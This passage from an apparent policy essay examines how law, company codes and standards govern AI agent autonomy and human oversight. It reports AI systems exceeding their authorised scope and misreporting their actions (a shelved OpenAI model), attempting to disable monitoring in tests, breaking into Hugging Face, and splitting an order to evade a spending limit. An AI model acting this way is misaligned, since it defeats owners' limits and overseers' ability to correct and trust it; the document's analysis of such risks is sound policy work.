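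She should first give her manager the error figures in writing and propose the alternative. Under the code, she should also be open about a system's limitations, so customers should at least learn that the agent will no longer ask. If the manager rejects all of this, the code gives her grounds to refuse to make the change, but it does not prevent the company from dismissing her and giving the task to a colleague.

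### Legal protection for refusing or reporting

Most American workers can lose their jobs for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. California bars employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in an illegal activity, but removing a confirmation screen from an AI system is probably legal, so this rule would probably not protect a developer who refused to do it. A few courts have gone further. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court held, in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, that a professional code can sometimes express a public policy that protects an employee from dismissal. The doctor who brought the case had objected to testing a drug that contained saccharin, and she lost because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. A developer who relied on a professional code's instruction to "avoid harm" would face the same problem, and her case would be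 weaker than the doctor's because she would have no professional licence.

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing. The EU's 2019 directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as consumer protection, product safety and privacy, and since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who reports a breach must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She may report it inside the company or go straight to an authority, but the directive protects public disclosure only in narrower circumstances. If the company then dismisses her, it must prove that it had another reason.

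The EU Whistleblower Directive does not protect an engineer who is told to remove an AI agent's payment confirmation step and reports only a breach of the ACM code. Her position would be stronger if the company still advertised that its agent "always asks before it pays", because she could then report misleading advertising. It would be stronger still if she worked on a recruitment agent in 2028 and the provider had relied on a confirmation step to meet its oversight duties, because removing that step could breach the AI Act. Even then, the directive would protect her report but give her no general right to refuse the work.

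California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage risk, and since January 2026 it has protected some whistleblowers among their employees. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

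The travel engineer meets none of these tests. Her employer trained no such model, she does not work in safety, and €50,000 a month falls far short of a catastrophe. The law was designed for dangers like those in the July break-in, so it does not cover most decisions about how much freedom a consumer agent gets.

### The argument over licensing

Sharma (2025) argues that legislators should make AI engineering a profession, with licences for people who build commercial products and with institutions through which engineers govern themselves. On this view, Choi's approach is incomplete because changing the standard of care is unlikely to reform the field without such institutions and a change of culture.

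The best argument for licensing engineers is that it makes their refusals effective. If the travel company needed a licensed engineer to approve the removal of a safeguard, it could not hand the task to someone unlicensed, and any licensed replacement would risk her career by agreeing. Licensing would also allow penalties for individuals who are barely affected by a fine on their company.

Licensing works well only if examiners know what to test. They can test whether an engineer can calculate the load on a beam, but they have no comparable method for proving that an AI agent will behave safely on websites it has never seen. An exam written today might soon be out of date. Unlicensed foreign developers could also sell to the same customers unless the law restricted the product as well.

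Professions can use licences to keep out competitors and raise their own pay, a danger Sharma also addresses. Volunteers who publish free software would find an exam and annual fees harder to bear than OpenAI would. If the largest companies employed most of the people who wrote the exam, it might reflect their methods.

A legislature could get some of the benefit of licensing without licensing every developer. Before a provider removes a safeguard that its conformity assessment relied on, the law could require a named engineer to sign a statement of the expected harm. It could also forbid the provider to punish anyone who refuses in good faith. The provider could still look for its most compliant engineer to sign. To make that harder, the law could require the provider to keep a record of every engineer who refused and why, and to show that record to an inspector on request.

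## Company codes, industry codes and standards as routes into law

A company can adopt its own rules without a licensing board. Suppose the travel company announces that its agent always asks before it spends more than €100. No law requires this, and the company could drop the rule at any time. But once customers, business partners or regulators rely on the rule, the law may hold the company to it. This can happen in at least six ways.

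### Six routes from a voluntary rule to a legal duty

A standards body could write the rule into a harmonised standard. The Court of Justice clarified the effect of such standards in 2016. James Elliott Construction had laid crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The court held that the harmonised standard for the rock was part of EU law, although a private body had written it. But the presumption attached to the standard did not stop an Irish court from deciding under contract law whether the rock was fit to sell. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is therefore fairly safe from inspectors, but a dissatisfied customer can still sue it under contract law.

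The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives providers limited protection. A provider can use the code to show compliance, but the European Commission does not have to presume that the provider complies.

The travel company could also bind itself through its advertising. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of tracking users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group. Google did not have to join the group, but it could not lawfully mislead people about following its code. The FTC could seek a fine only because Google was already under an order. For a first deception, the FTC can usually get little more than an order to stop.

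EU consumer law expressly treats a trader as misleading consumers if it says that a code binds it, breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in that code, and is likely to influence their purchases by doing so. A commitment that an AI system will always ask the user before spending more than €100 is firm and verifiable, but a promise to "put people first" is too vague to count.

Contracts make private rules binding on the parties. Robert Jacobsen, who wrote free software for model railways, let anyone copy it if they credited the authors and marked their changes. A company copied it without doing so. In 2008 a US appeals court held that these terms were enforceable conditions, so breaking them could infringe copyright. An employer that buys the travel agent for its staff could likewise write the €100 rule into the purchase contract and claim damages if the agent broke it.

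A court may also consider a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care. After a shopper slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart in Indiana, the trial judge let the jury treat the store's employee manual as a measure of the care the law required. The state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2002 because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. The jury could consider the manual as evidence of what was reasonable, but it did not set the legal standard. This seems right, since lawyers would otherwise advise companies not to write safety rules. Industry codes can serve as evidence too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. A developer that falls below that standard might therefore have to justify this to an American jury.

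The last route is a statute that makes a company publish its rules and then follow them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53's main disclosure duties apply to developers above both its computing threshold and its $500 million revenue threshold. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

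The act's definition of catastrophic risk directly addresses autonomy. It includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and one that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. The act does not cover an AI travel agent that overspends, because the harm would be far below its threshold for a catastrophe.

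Under California's SB 53, each company decides what its framework promises. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that exceeds its authority in more than 1% of test tasks, and another promises to "carefully consider" such results. If both release a model that exceeds its authority in 3% of tasks, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the first for breaking its promise, but would have trouble showing that the second had broken its own. This gives companies a reason to be vague. Legislators could fix this by requiring every framework to contain measurable limits, as the European code does.

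### European standards on human oversight

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI Act's standards, which the European Commission requested in 2023 and originally wanted by April 2025. The standard on human oversight, which also covers logging and transparency, was still a draft in the autumn of 2026.

Once the draft standard is finished, national standards bodies have to approve it and the Commission has to publish its reference in the Official Journal before it gives any presumption of conformity. Until then, the provider of a recruitment agent can use the draft as a guide to Article 14 but cannot rely on it as a defence. If the standards come too late or prove inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

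One standard has to cover exam-marking software, border control systems and everything else on the high-risk list. It will therefore probably set out how providers should choose and test oversight measures, without specific limits such as how many cases a recruiter may review in an hour. Standards for particular products could be more precise, but they would take even longer to develop.

### How the EU Code of Practice came about

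General-purpose models have no harmonised standard yet. To fill the gap, independent experts drafted a code of practice in a process organised by the European Commission. Companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive drafts through four working groups. Written feedback on the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was due by 30 March 2025, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025.

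*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

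The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the AI Act but must show in its own way that it meets them. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

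### Loss of control and agents in the code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks. One is loss of control, the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final text removes them from the compulsory list but still directs providers to consider them when looking for further risks.

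The chapter lists autonomy among the possible sources of risk. Providers have to consider whether a model can operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and evade oversight, and how much human oversight it will have in use. The chapter sets no maximum level of autonomy. It names agents as one example of where safety measures such as model identifiers and incident-monitoring tools might help, but providers may choose other measures.

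The chapter applies to models, not to the products built on them. The developer of the travel agent's model should therefore think about how companies will connect it to bank cards, but the travel company has no duties under the code.

### How much the code leaves to providers

Each provider defines its own risk tiers. These must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also add a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. Samwald and colleagues do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

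Suppose two providers each find that their model tries to disable monitoring in 3 of every 1,000 simulated tasks. If one has set its limit at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 5 in 1,000, the first must withhold its model, while the second may release an equally dangerous one. Both must justify their limits to the AI Office, so the outcome depends on whether its staff can recognise a bad justification.

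Providers must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a search. This rule is generous to providers, because they could offer terms that few evaluators would accept.

The reporting duties are stronger. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed report that includes test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The report must also state the principles the provider wants the model to follow and how the model should rank conflicting instructions, so a company code becomes part of a regulatory file. If the model behaves quite differently from the description, the AI Office can question the provider about it, though a single departure would not necessarily break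 the law.

Signing the code is not a complete defence either, since under its own terms adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". However, when the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments the provider has made under the code.

### Voluntary codes under Article 95

Article 95 of the AI Act requires the AI Office and member states to encourage codes of conduct, which are much weaker than the similarly named codes of practice. Companies can use them to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. Companies, industry associations and campaign groups can all write them.

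Travel companies could use Article 95 of the AI Act to agree that their AI agents will meet the human oversight requirements of Article 14. But a company that signed such a code and ignored it would not be breaking the Act, because the Act never required oversight of its agent. Following the code would not give the company a presumption of conformity either. The main legal risk would come from consumer law, if the company had advertised its membership. An Article 95 code is still useful for trying out a rule before legislators make it compulsory, if someone publishes how often members comply.

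### What three company codes say about autonomy

The codes that developers write for their own models influence autonomy most directly. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejected systems with "high degrees of autonomy" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026, turns that position into rules.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) is a close reading of the draft code. Under the code, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide its actions from human auditors. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without fresh authorisation. A web page or another AI system has no authority to instruct the model by default. If a model can complete a task only by meaningfully violating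 the code, it must fail the task.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement. It gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not resist correction through lies, sabotage or escape. On long tasks it should look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person, such as asking a question and working on something else meanwhile. It should take particular care before a destructive action, since that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

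OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to Microsoft's draft. Since 2025 the Spec has required an agent to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop. The Spec also forbids the model to pursue its own survival or gather resources as ends in themselves.

The travel agent's €600 limit would fit any of the three codes. The codes differ more on unexpected choices, such as whether to book the last cheap seat while the owner is asleep. OpenAI's and Microsoft's texts focus on what she agreed to in advance, while Anthropic's gives more weight to what she could lose by waiting and whether the booking can be undone.

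| Code | Who can change it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft | Microsoft, after a public consultation | Microsoft, alongside its existing internal and external reviews | The model has failed, even if it finished the task |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, with comments from outside experts and its own models | Mainly Anthropic, which publishes test results for its models | Anthropic may retrain or restrict the model |
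| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, which publishes each new version | Mainly OpenAI, through its own tests | OpenAI may retrain the model or cancel its release |

In each case the company writes the rules, judges whether its model follows them and chooses the remedy. A customer has no claim under the code itself and must use one of the legal routes above.

A company's code would not be a reliable control even if the company were completely honest, because a developer cannot be sure that training will produce the behaviour it wants. Microsoft calls its draft code a "north star" and not a guarantee of current performance. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, explains that the company is not yet using the draft in training. A revised version is due around the end of 2026 and will guide models from 2027.

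A buyer also has to find out which code applies. Microsoft's code covers its own MAI models but not the other models it hosts. GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, includes an MAI model, so the code covers that model but not the rest of the product. Hennis suggests that buyers treat the code as evidence of the supplier's position and ask which model family each feature uses.

Microsoft has other internal rules that may be more relevant to consumer agents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers capabilities that threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and leaves lesser risks to the company's general AI policies. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a revised internal standard that separates the duties of developers and deployers and adapts safeguards to agents. This general standard, if any, would cover an agent that buys too much toner.

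### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a major release because it did not meet the company's own standard. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. It expected the model to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it had fallen short on safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

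*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. Both failures concerned autonomy, and an agent with both is especially hard to supervise because it may exceed its permission and then leave this out of its report.

This is good evidence that a company standard can lead a company to make a real sacrifice. OpenAI gave up a launch that was a few weeks away, and its testers found the problem before any customer did. A regulator that learned of the model only after its release would have been much slower.

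OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is weaker evidence that such standards are enough. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A competitor with the same test results could have gone ahead, and so could OpenAI if it had needed the revenue more. If a later model passes, customers will have to rely largely on what OpenAI discloses to tell whether the model behaves better or the standard has changed.

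The law could make the next such decision depend less on goodwill. If a large developer's SB 53 framework ruled out releasing a model with these results, releasing it would violate the law. The European code would probably have required outside testing, because a model with worse tendencies than its predecessor could hardly qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models.

### China's compulsory ethics review

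China has made ethics review a legal duty. Rules that took effect in December 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies to review scientific work that carries ethical risks. In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued trial measures that adapt this system to AI.

The organisation's own ethics committee, or an outside one it engages, examines a project before work starts. Under the 2023 rules, a committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. Its review covers issues such as fairness, privacy and whether people can control the system. It can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and must keep reviewing approved work. Projects on a special list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that put safety or personal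 health at risk.

A medical agent that adjusts doses could therefore need two reviews, while a travel agent would not be on the list. The review takes place during research and development, when the design is still easy to change. Its weakness is that "controllable" has no precise meaning. The company also appoints most of the committee, whose members may find it hard to reject a product that their employer has already announced.

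China requires ethics review but leaves much of the ethical judgement to the reviewers. SB 53 obliges a company to keep its promises, but nobody else has to approve them. A legislature could combine the two approaches by having outside reviewers approve a measurable limit and a regulator enforce it.

### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when their users tell them not to. The law would treat agents as having duties of their own, without giving them rights or legal personality. People could then judge an agent's conduct much as they judge a person's, without having to prove what its developer knew.

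O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about "AI henchmen", their term for agents that are loyal to their principals but ready to break the law for them. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent does not fear prison, so an official who replaced staff with agents could remove an important check on abuse of power. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring law-following agents is strongest in government, where the law could forbid the use of any agent unless its developer had shown that it obeys the law.

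The EU code already contains a modest version of the idea. Its list of dangerous tendencies includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have. Providers must look for this tendency, but they do not have to build a law-following model.

The proposal suits clear and serious crimes best. An agent trained to respect computer-access law should not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever its test rewarded. Much of the law is harder to apply. An agent may have to decide whether a competitor's price list is a trade secret, or which country's law governs a booking made in Lisbon for a customer in Texas. If it refuses whenever it is unsure, it will be nearly useless. Some laws are also unjust, and an agent that strictly obeyed a censorship law would help enforce it. Developers could limit these problems by starting with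 a short list of serious offences and having the agent refer doubtful cases to a person.

Obeying the law is also no substitute for a limit on autonomy. The shopping agent that split a €300 toner order into four broke no criminal law, and a law-abiding agent could do the same unless its owner's spending limit were legally binding.

### Expertise and speed against influence and weak enforcement

Codes are quicker to write than laws. Microsoft spent five to six months on its draft, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Experts wrote the EU code in less than a year. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the Act's high-risk duties will not start until December 2027. Quick revision is valuable when a product gains new tools every few months. This speed also explains why company codes used the term "stopping condition" before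 any statute on consumer agents did.

Writing a code takes expertise that legislatures lack. The people who know how a model misreports its actions mostly work for the company that trained it or test models for a living, and many of them have a stake in what the code requires. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the committee drafting the AI Act's standards came from companies or consultancies. This does not prove that the standards are weak, since some of those companies sell safety testing and would gain from strict ones. But a campaign group with two staff will struggle to attend meetings to which a large company can send many engineers.

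Public access to standards helps a little. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to certain harmonised standards on toys, because they are part of EU law. Rejected applicants could therefore argue for free access to the standard on human oversight too. Paying independent experts to take part in the drafting would help more, because they could influence the standard instead of only reading it once it is finished.

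Enforcement is the larger problem for company codes, because their most useful promises concern tests and internal decisions that outsiders rarely see. A legislature could let developers write the detailed rules but require an outside body to test whether their models follow them, publish the failure rate and tell the regulator when a company lowers a limit. This would keep most of the speed of company rule-making, but companies would no longer judge their own compliance.

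### When a code and the law conflict

A company code that is stricter than the law seldom causes a legal problem, because the company can usually follow both. If the law lets an AI system make purchases without approval but the company promises that it will ask first, the system can ask. Problems arise when the law requires something the code forbids. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that its policy promised to delete, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a private promise does not excuse a company from obeying a court order, so it had to comply until the order ended that September.

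A powerful customer can also refuse a company's rules. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms barring the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A limit that exists only in a contract lasts only while both sides want it or one side is able to insist on it. Consumer agents raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

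Microsoft's draft code could conflict with Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act if Congress passed it. The draft ranks an operator's policies above a user's preferences. Suppose a travel company, as the operator, tells its AI agent to favour hotels that pay commission. The model might follow that instruction under Microsoft's code, but the bill would forbid the agent to benefit at the traveller's expense. Hennis points out that Microsoft's ranking governs only the model's behaviour and does not alter anyone's legal obligations, so the travel company could not defend itself by showing that the model had followed the code. Passing the bill would not by itself change the model's behaviour, so the travel company would have to change its instructions, and Microsoft might have to retrain the model.

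A company's rules on stopping a model could also conflict with the law. A model trained never to resist interruption might halt in the middle of adjusting a patient's insulin, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can be stopped in a safe state. The provider must comply with the law, so it could use separate software to return the pump to a fixed rate before cutting off the model.
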